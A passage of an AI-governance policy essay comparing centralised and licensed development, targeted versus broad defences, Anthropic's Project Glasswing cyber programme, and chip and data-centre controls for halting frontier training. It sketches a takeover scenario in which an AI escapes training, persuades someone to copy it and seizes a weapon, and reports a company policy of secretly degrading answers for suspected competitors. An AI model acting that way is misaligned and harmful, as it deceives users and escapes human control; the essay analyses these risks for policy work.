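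Developers are also less independent than a simple count suggests. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) noted that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon both seemed content to let others lead, while their companies continued to build models and held large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to 新智元, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it offered his job to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and raised the possibility of merging the two companies, but Amodei declined both. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals after a financial crash, as happened with the railways, unless regulators act first.

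### Four possible end states

A limit on developers could lead to a single national or international project, a few licensed companies, or many developers under common rules. Each arrangement gives different people the power to prevent or cause a disaster.

| End state | Who can stop a reckless decision? | Who can abuse control? | What happens if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | The president, the project's leaders, and any board with legal power over them | The president and the project's leaders | No other domestic team can take over, and a foreign rival may lead |
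| One international project | Member governments, through votes and shutdown controls | The largest member, or all members acting against outsiders | Members may withdraw and race one another |
| A few licensed companies | The licensing authority, helped by rivals and staff who report dangers | Executives, and officials who grant licences | Other companies can continue, unless the failure is a catastrophe |
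| Many developers under common rules | A regulator, if it can monitor them all | Any developer that evades the rules | Others replace a failed company, but weak enforcement exposes everyone to the least careful developer |

A national project has the shortest chain of command, so a careful government could halt a dangerous training run within hours, but a careless or ambitious one could push ahead just as quickly. Some people who see advantages in centralising still oppose an American project because they expect a president to appoint someone who doesn't take the dangers seriously.

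An international project could make it harder for one leader to act alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively prefers a joint project led by democracies to a purely American one, regulated private companies or a UN project. Its model is Intelsat, which countries founded in 1964 to build and own a global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

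The proposed founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The US would have 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would receive 10 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the US could make most decisions alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

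This rule limits the US less than it seems to. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all 23 per cent, and only the other shares counted, the US would have 68 per cent of the vote and could reach two-thirds by itself. The real check is that five other founders would still have to agree. Forethought's examples of major decisions are the goals that developers give the AI, the release of model weights and deployment. The US could order a large training run without anyone else's consent unless the treaty added such runs to the list.

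Forethought's project would also speed up AI at first. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to gain a lead big enough to allow pauses later. If the members then refused to pause, dangerous AI would have arrived sooner with little benefit.

Licensing a few companies would preserve some competition. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that a government may lose influence over a single AI provider that becomes too big to fail. It also says that a more decentralised market makes it harder to control access to powerful AI and agree on safety practices, and recommends that policymakers define how much concentration is acceptable. That recommendation is sensible, but no one has shown that a particular number of companies, such as three or six, gives the right balance between these risks.

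Licensed companies could also cooperate against the public. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the companies' worries about competition law had made many people suspicious of their motives. Companies that can agree to slow down could also agree to keep newcomers out, so a licensing authority would have to monitor their cooperation as well as their models.

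Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a few private companies shouldn't decide who may study advanced AI, though he accepts that it could cause catastrophes. As an example of how a leading company can use its position, he cites a policy Anthropic introduced in 2026 that could secretly worsen its model's answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski proposes a research commons, with public and charitable funding, where independent scientists could work on frontier AI.

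Konwinski argues that openness makes technology safer because more people can find and correct mistakes, as they have in medicine and aviation. Those fields learned partly from accidents that killed a limited number of people. The comparison works well for flaws researchers can find in a laboratory, but much less well for a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

### Domination or uncontrolled spread

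The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt objects even to a well-intentioned dominant project. He compares it to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enormous power and corrupts even those who want to use it well. A project able to take over the world would suddenly leave everyone else, including governments, dependent on its goodwill. Cotton-Barratt thinks this is wrong in itself, just as slavery is wrong even when the master is kind.

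Cotton-Barratt also expects such power to change the people who hold it. Most people behave reasonably well partly because they depend on others who can criticise, refuse or punish them. The leaders of a dominant project would no longer face that pressure, and the project would attract people who want power. Several projects could restrain one another, though a small number might collude. He presents this as a deliberately one-sided case and accepts that a single project may still be the best available option.

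The opposing view is that it would be worse for large numbers of people to have AI that can design superweapons. Nuclear deterrence has worked among a few governments that want to survive. With thousands of owners, at least one might be willing to use such a weapon or start a war by mistake. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, whereas a government that restricts them can release them later. Some who hold this view add that even a dictator might give everyone a good life, because advanced AI would make that very cheap.

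The last point depends on the dictator's motives, which Cotton-Barratt distrusts. The argument about irreversibility is stronger, but a permanent dictatorship would be irreversible too. Restricting AI keeps the option of sharing it later only if those in control remain willing to give up power, or if someone else can make them. Enforcing the restriction adds to the difficulty because it may require the same few governments to inspect laboratories and computers around the world, which would give them surveillance powers as well as the best AI.

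### Safeguards on those who remain

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise AI, but describes how a US government project could limit the damage if AI were centralised. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or block new training runs. Both senior leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Employees who disagreed with a decision could have a representative raise their concerns anonymously, and the project would have to resolve the dispute as well as record it. Internal auditors would check how managers handled risk, while a separate team estimated the chance of catastrophe at each stage. The project would also plan for an attempted power grab by its own members.

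Technical staff would probably be the first to notice a dangerous ability, so in an emergency they would need a fast way to warn senior officials. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A faster warning would help officials who didn't know about the danger and wanted to stop, but it would do little to restrain ambitious ones who wanted to continue.

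Other safeguards would share the benefits of AI more widely. Forethought suggests, for example, that a central project do only the first stage of training and the safety tests. Many private companies would then adapt its models and compete to sell them. This would separate the power to build the most capable models from the power to profit from them, though the central project could still deny a company access to its models.

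If there were several developers, governments could require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth or less of the effective compute used for its best one. Effective compute is processing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If effective compute grew only as fast as hardware, by a factor of 2.5 a year, this rule would limit the leader's advantage to about two and a half years. Better algorithms would shorten this lead. But every sale would create another copy that someone could steal, so the rule would trade some security for a better balance of power.

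Under the international design, countries outside the project would also benefit if they stopped training frontier models. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. These benefits would give them a reason not to steal the weights or build a rival. The sovereignty promise is the hardest to rely on, because a country without advanced AI could do little to enforce it.

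Forethought itself worries that a project might ignore checks and balances once it became powerful enough. A law requiring a board's approval works only while the project obeys it. Physical controls may be more dependable. In Forethought's design, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Every founder's leaders would also have access to kill switches for the data centres.

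These controls have gaps too. A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so splitting the key protects a stored copy better than one already in use. If each founder could use the kill switches alone, any of them could stop a reckless project, but could also threaten to shut down a safe one to win an unrelated dispute. Half the data centres would be in the United States, where the government could seize the buildings and try to disable the switches. The other founders would then have to notice and act before it succeeded.

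## Should scarce defences target particular AI systems or protect society broadly?

Kill switches and well-guarded weights protect the public only against the AI systems that have them. A developer who doesn't use these safeguards, or a thief with a copy of a model, could still use AI to attack a power grid. Governments therefore have to decide how much effort to put into controlling a few dangerous AI systems and how much into making the grid harder for anyone to attack.

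Targeted defence focuses on particular dangerous AI systems and the people who build or hold them, for example by securing a developer's computers, screening its customers or keeping a risky model off the market. Broad defence protects society against harm from any AI system, through measures such as better cybersecurity, disease monitoring and backup power for hospitals. Few people would do only one, but both draw on the same limited money, political attention and skilled staff, so assigning experts to protect an AI company leaves fewer to protect water utilities.

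### The case for targeting a few systems

The offence-defence balance is security scholars' term for whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Attackers often have it because they need only one opening that defenders have failed to close. If a country hardened 10,000 utilities so well that each had only a 0.1 per cent chance of still containing a usable flaw, the chance that at least one of them did would be over 99.99 per cent.

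The argument for targeting particular AI systems is much stronger for pandemics than for attacks on local utilities, because it depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. An attacker with an engineered disease may need to succeed only once to cause a pandemic. If someone breaks into a single water utility, they may harm one town, but hardening the other utilities will still have prevented most of the possible damage.

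Targeting is also easier when a dangerous ability, such as a certain hacking skill, first appears in models from only a few companies, because defenders then know what to guard. This advantage is temporary, since open-weight models were only four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in 2026.

A hostile AI system could also break laws that bind its opponents. It might copy itself onto hacked servers or pay helpers with stolen money, while a company's defensive system would need permission to enter anyone else's computers. Defenders have advantages too, such as help from the police and legal access to money. Nobody has shown which side's advantages are greater, but a government that stops a dangerous system before anyone deploys it avoids the contest.

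Some writers on AI takeover propose a "single domain theorem". It holds that if winning in one domain, such as hacking or biological weapons, is enough for a takeover, attackers who can win there defeat the whole defence. Its supporters assert this without proving it, and as worded it is true almost by definition. It leaves open the more important question of whether success in any single domain would be enough.

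In the usual illustration, an AI system escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. This plan requires hacking, persuasion and control of a weapon, and defenders could stop it at any of these steps. If the system had an independent 50 per cent chance of success at each step, the plan would work only one time in eight.

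A weaker version of the claim is more convincing. If five domains each give a hostile system an independent 10 per cent chance of taking over, the total risk is 41 per cent. Halving the risk in one domain cuts the total only to 38 per cent, but halving the chance that the system ever attacks cuts the total to about 20 per cent. However, the same reasoning counts against targeting, because a single unnoticed hostile system can defeat a defence that covers all the others.

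### An invented example of the costs

The figures in this example are invented only to show how the comparison works. Guarding an AI developer costs 10 units and hardening a utility costs 0.1, so guarding six developers costs 60 units and hardening 10,000 utilities costs 1,000. If both methods worked perfectly, guarding would be cheaper as long as there were fewer than 100 developers. A government with only 60 units could guard all six developers but harden just 600 utilities, leaving the other 9,400 vulnerable.

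Neither method works perfectly in practice. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a threatening system goes unnoticed or gets past its guards, and that an attack is certain unless the guards prevent it. Suppose also that hardening prevents 90 per cent of the damage from an attack. The table shows the cost of each defence plus the average damage it would leave.

| Damage from an attack on unprotected utilities | Guard six developers | Harden 10,000 utilities | Do both |
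|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 560 | 1,500 | 1,110 |
| 20,000 | 2,060 | 3,000 | 1,260 |
| 100,000 | 10,060 | 11,000 | 2,060 |

Guarding alone is cheapest for a small attack. Once the possible damage exceeds about 11,000 units, hardening the utilities as well is worthwhile, because it prevents most of the damage from systems that the guards miss.

The chance of missing a system should also rise with the number of developers. If the guards at each developer have an independent 2 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 11 per cent with six developers and 87 per cent with a hundred. If an attack would cause losses of 20,000 units, hardening alone becomes cheaper than guarding alone at eight developers, even if several attacks would do no more damage than one. The original figure of 100 is therefore far too high and makes targeting look better than it is, unless the guards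 almost never fail.

Hardening may also cost less than it appears. Better-protected utilities would suffer fewer ordinary attacks, and if this saved 400 units, the break-even point in the original comparison would fall from 100 developers to 60. Many utilities use the same software. If defenders could protect all 10,000 utilities by fixing 20 shared products at 10 units each, the break-even point would fall to 20 developers. But each utility would still have to install the fixes, which can take much longer than placing guards at a few known companies.

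### The case for protecting society broadly

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single choke point. If a breakthrough made dangerous models much cheaper to train, a society that had relied on restricting them would have few other defences. Nuclear weapons are hard to build without enriched uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI, because the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the most advanced models within months. At least for actors that train their own models, this probably understates the importance of advanced chips, which are also physical and scarce.

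Kapoor and Narayanan also expect restrictions to keep growing. A government that wanted to keep an ability out of the wrong hands permanently would have to restrict open-weight models, then online access to capable closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where the restrictions would stop.

Their alternative is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. When the internet let malicious programs spread between computers and cause billions of dollars in damage, software makers improved their testing and updates and paid outsiders to report flaws. Society did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools called fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can use them, but defenders have gained more because they have better access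 to the systems they test.

The comparison with fuzzers is limited because a fuzzer may reveal a flaw, but an attacker usually needs skill to turn it into a break-in, and recent AI models can supply some of that skill. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could give attackers the advantage for a time and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. They also think restricting access might help in the short term. They therefore disagree with supporters of targeting mainly about how long a restriction can last and what society should do in the meantime.

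In biology, broad defences would focus on what an attacker needs besides information. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders, and governments could track dangerous materials. These measures would work equally well whether the attacker had learned from a textbook, a stolen model or a model built by an unmonitored developer.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI capability leads to harm. Someone develops it, it spreads, and someone uses it in a way that causes an initial harm and then wider damage. Limits on developers act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the later ones by making dangerous use less likely, preventing it from causing the initial harm, or reducing the wider damage. If terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid, for example, countries could agree to prosecute them, grid operators could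 use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and hospitals could install backup power.

Bernardi and colleagues want societal adaptation to complement limits on developers, which they expect to become less practical as AI gets cheaper. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. If governments restricted all systems above a fixed level of capability, they might eventually have to supervise individual citizens. Restricting only the most advanced systems at any given time would be easier to maintain, but older systems would be free to spread and society would still have to adapt to them.

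Adaptation can also preserve good uses that a restriction would block. Removing a model's knowledge of viruses might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder medical researchers. Better screening of DNA orders would cause the researchers much less trouble.

Societies don't build broad defences automatically. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies and organisations to work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They see this as a reason to improve ordinary policymaking, but it is also a reason to doubt that broad defences will be ready in time to replace a limit on developers, even if they would be a better use of resources.

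Donors face a similar choice. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* argues that resilience is neglected compared with efforts to prevent the deployment of unsafe AI, and probably easier to achieve. The charity gave CNAS $156,770 to study how the US government could better detect and respond to threats from advanced AI. An extra dollar may well achieve more in a neglected area, but that is weak evidence about how a government should divide a much larger budget.

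### When extra layers add little

Advocates of broad defence often recommend several layers of protection, so that one can stop what another misses. If each of three layers independently stops 90 per cent of attacks, one attack in a thousand gets through all three. But if the layers fail together, as many as one in ten could get through. Layers might fail together if an alarm, a camera and an electronic lock shared a power supply, or if several security products relied on the same AI model.

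Layers also work better against accidents than against intelligent opponents, because an attacker can test each layer and aim for its weakest point. A state's hackers might get past a firewall, antivirus software and ordinary access controls with little extra effort for each. One very secure layer would then protect better than several cheap ones. A single strong layer is also better when the budget is too small to do several things well, or when extra equipment makes a system too complicated to check properly.

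In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) doubts that even powerful, well-behaved AGI systems could reliably protect people from hostile ones. Attacking may be easier than defending, and the good systems might lack resources or not be trusted with enough authority. Byrnes doesn't expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or resilience to solve these problems. The remaining options are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AGI that doesn't let people correct it.

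This argument concerns systems far more capable than those hackers can obtain in 2026, so it does not weaken the case for protecting a hospital's computers today. It is a serious objection to letting much more powerful systems spread and trusting resilience to contain them. But anyone able to stop every AGI project by force would also have the kind of dominance that Cotton-Barratt warns against.

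### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried restricting a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, while using it to strengthen society's defences. Anthropic (2026) reported that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. The company didn't release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could look for flaws in their own software.

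Anthropic explained in a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It also expected other companies to build similar models soon. The restriction was therefore meant to give defenders a head start. Some researchers call this an adaptation buffer, meaning the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability.

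Anthropic chose partners whose software many other organisations use, which is the same approach as fixing 20 shared products instead of 10,000 utilities. But Quartz (2026) reported that energy, water and healthcare had little representation at first. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries in June, according to CyberScoop.

The partners quickly found many flaws, and some were also quick to fix them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that the programme had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July. That figure counts discoveries, which improve security only once the software is fixed.

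Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic has itself scanned this software with Mythos Preview and other models. The table compares the number of reports and repairs in May, from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), with the figures Anthropic (2026) published in November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
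|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

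This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because maintainers had received some of the reports only recently and may have fixed other flaws without announcing it. Some reports may also be wrong. Outside experts confirmed 94 per cent of the possible flaws they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 63 per cent of its reports to maintainers without that check. However, a flaw counts as fixed as soon as a repair is available, even if most users haven't installed it.

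*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is more critical. It counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the same figure. The ledger is probably incomplete, since VulnCheck found 442 published vulnerability records that it could attribute to Anthropic. Even the higher figure of 629 leaves most of the reported flaws without a known fix.

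Many of the flaws may also be less serious than Anthropic's models rated them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that in cases rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 recorded vulnerabilities, and treats this as evidence that the danger is exaggerated. But the number could be low because defenders repaired the flaws before attackers could use them, which is what Glasswing was supposed to achieve. The figure excludes flaws that remain secret.

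The benefit of restricting Mythos Preview also depends on how much better it was than models attackers could already use. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier disputes that it was better at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. If he is right, the restriction gave defenders little extra time. But according to Anthropic's May update, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. The model's advantage may therefore have been greater in carrying out attacks than in finding individual flaws.

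By October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough and promised to send engineers to help protect power, water and transport systems. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic offered projects free scans, but VulnCheck objects that these leave more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had judged that 19 of 34 such reports were not vulnerabilities and were still assessing nine.

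Funding repairs may therefore help more than running another scan. Organisations that control their own code can often repair it faster, as Mozilla did. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, its customers used a public Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws. Volunteer maintainers had much less capacity, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

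Anthropic has also moved from restricting a whole model to restricting what each user can do with it. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its publicly available models block most cybersecurity work, while approved professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. The Hacker News described a test of 50 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, in which the safeguards blocked every task without approval and 46 at the most restricted level. At the next level, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

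This leaves Anthropic to decide who can defend themselves with its best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) noted that both companies were gaining this power. A small hospital may need protection as much as a large bank but find it harder to get approval or hire someone to use the model. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, and want governments to help schools, hospitals and small businesses test their defences too.

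The attacks on Firefox by the open-weight model GLM-5.3 showed that a repair can help attackers until it reaches users, which makes it more urgent for defenders to get repairs onto people's computers quickly. Restricting the most advanced closed model does not stop attackers from using repairs this way.

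## Can control of chips and data centres stop others from training such systems?

Project Glasswing gave defenders time to prepare for a model that Anthropic had already built. To stop other actors from training such models, governments would have to control something every developer needs. Data and algorithms are hard to control because anyone who has them can copy them and send them abroad. Compute depends on physical chips from a few suppliers, so most proposals to limit training start with chips.

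Much of the detailed work on controlling compute comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to superintelligence development. Its researchers have a reason to present a halt as practical, so the obstacles they admit deserve particular attention.

### Few suppliers and large buildings

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies make most high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography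 machines that advanced factories need to print the finest circuits.

Each of these machines weighs about 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The website estimates that even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce the whole supply chain. But a country can train large models without reproducing all of it. China already makes some notable AI chips, and a developer can make up for slower chips by using more chips and electricity.

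Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. At 40 per cent of its capacity, as in the earlier example, an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 32,000 chips to finish in that time. The table applies the same calculation to other runs. It assumes that a chip costs $30,000, roughly the price of an H100 in 2025, and uses 700 watts, excluding cooling.

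| Size of training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.2 megawatts | $10 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 2 megawatts | $100 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 22 megawatts | $1 billion |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (estimate for GPT-6 Astra) | 300,000 | 210 megawatts | $9 billion |

Satellites can spot the larger sites by their size, power lines and waste heat. A government could put a data centre inside a mountain and generate the power there, but the generators would still need fuel. *If Anyone Builds It* calculates that 10,000 advanced chips would use about one tanker of diesel a day, so 32,000 chips would need about three a day for the 90 days.

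Scher and colleagues think investigators could probably find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The argument from visibility is therefore strong for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP but much weaker for a limit of 10²⁴, which a developer could exceed with 320 chips in three months or 100 chips in less than ten months.

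### A draft agreement, step by step

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a draft treaty led by the United States and China. Both countries would sit on the treaty's executive council, and a technical body would run it from day to day. Whether governments would sign or enforce such a treaty is a separate question from whether its controls could work.

Members would first locate their chips. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would count as a covered cluster. Each government would give the technical body a register of its covered clusters, with their locations and chip serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving any AI chips would require two weeks' notice and the body's approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, because someone might repair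 them.

Covered clusters would then have to be in monitored buildings. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their owners, while the owners of smaller clusters would send their chips to a secure site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The technical body would start with the largest sites:

- on the first day, clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents;
- by day 10, those above 1,000;
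- by day 100, those above 100;
- by the second year, everything above 16.

This timetable comes from an appendix and doesn't match the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to find and move every covered cluster. The appendix is more believable because small clusters are hard to find.

Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory until they were installed at a declared site. Factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to countries outside the agreement. Sales of chip-making machines, even between members, would need the consent of the whole executive council, because a buyer could build factories, leave the treaty and keep producing chips for years.

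The treaty would then limit what people do with the chips:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban |

Before a run in the monitored range, the developer would hand over its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The code could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could pause a run that produced worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions to the limits for areas such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

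Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s as the cut-off because a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume low-precision arithmetic and efficient use, which give each chip about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At the lower rate in the first table, reaching 10²⁴ would take five years. Either way, an owner who stayed below the cut-off could not easily train a forbidden model.

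The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is very strict. It is one hundredth of the threshold in California's law and a third of the compute that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. The treaty would therefore ban some training runs no larger than those behind models that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that better algorithms keep increasing what a developer can do with the same compute.

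Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, which makes it hard to base limits on ability, though such limits would be more direct than limits on compute. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests of a finished model can miss dangers the testers haven't thought of. They would instead use tests to adjust the compute threshold, so that regulators would lower it if a new model matched an older one with less compute.

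Limits on cluster size need to be set as carefully as limits on training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that regulatory proposals use a figure of 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s at full speed, or three times as many as a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. A developer could stay well under that cluster limit and still exceed a limit on total compute by training for longer.

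To find violations, the draft relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections. Governments would offer asylum to people who reported secret projects, and to their families. If the executive council ordered an inspection of a suspicious site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. However, all council members would have to agree to the inspection, and at first those members would be the United States and China. Each could therefore block inspections of its own territory, where the other would most want to look. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no government has yet requested one.

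### Which checks already work

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, July 2025) graded how ready each tool was, from low (no working prototype) to high (no technological obstacle to using it).

Governments can already track chips through sales records and count them during site visits, and Barnett and colleagues rate both methods highly. Getting a chip to report its own location is harder. A trusted server could send the chip a message and time the reply, which only that chip could produce because it requires a secret key stored inside it. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, there and back, it must be within 600 kilometres and can't be in China. A slow reply wouldn't prove that the chip is farther away, since networks are often slow.

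Modern chips have secure components that might support a location check, but in late 2025 they lacked the software for it, and owners could refuse to install an update. A government that copied a chip's secret key could also answer the check from a computer near the server while the chip was elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues give location tracking in hardware a low grade.

Inspectors can distinguish training from inference partly by how chips communicate. In ordinary training, large numbers of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, whereas inference needs much less traffic between them. Inspectors could therefore require the chips to be connected by cables that are fast enough to serve users but too slow to train efficiently. They could also measure a data centre's power use, or repeat some of the work its owner declared and check whether the results match.

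Barnett and colleagues give a high grade to data-centre-level monitoring but a low one to monitoring through software or the chips themselves. A year later, Scher (2026) was more cautious in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, naming checks on chip use as the main area that still needed significant research. The slow-cable method also relies on the training methods of 2025. In reinforcement learning, a model produces a large number of answers, which is inference, before the developer adjusts its weights. The more developers rely on reinforcement learning, the harder it becomes to tell training from inference. If inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, the draft treaty would require its owner to switch it off.

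Tamper resistance is much further along for buildings than for chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and inspectors could use similar equipment in data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to build controls into the chips as well. One design would stop a chip after a set number of operations. Another, offline licensing, would stop it working unless a regulator renewed its licence. They accept that these hardware changes aren't ready to use.

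Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand covert attacks by a capable state. They had seen little progress by late 2025. Once this security was developed, manufacturers would have to produce secure chips or modify existing ones, which Scher and colleagues think could take another year or two if authorities already knew where the chips were. A state that no longer cared about getting caught would be harder to stop, because it could spend as long as it needed taking the chips apart.

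Inspections need no new technology. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant since 1978, and a data centre is easy to recognise from the inside. But inspectors have to know where the data centre is. The most mature tools therefore work best on developers who declare their sites, while the tools that might reveal a hidden cluster are the weakest.

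Barnett and colleagues also consider halting the production of advanced AI chips, which would avoid some of these difficulties. Rival governments could use satellite images and electricity consumption to check for themselves that a factory had shut down. But a halt would leave all existing chips in use. It would also give up the benefits of new ones, which is why Scher and colleagues prefer monitoring.

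### Export controls and smuggling in late 2026

Today's controls are much narrower. American export rules are meant to keep advanced chips away from China and certain other countries, and they don't limit what American companies may train.

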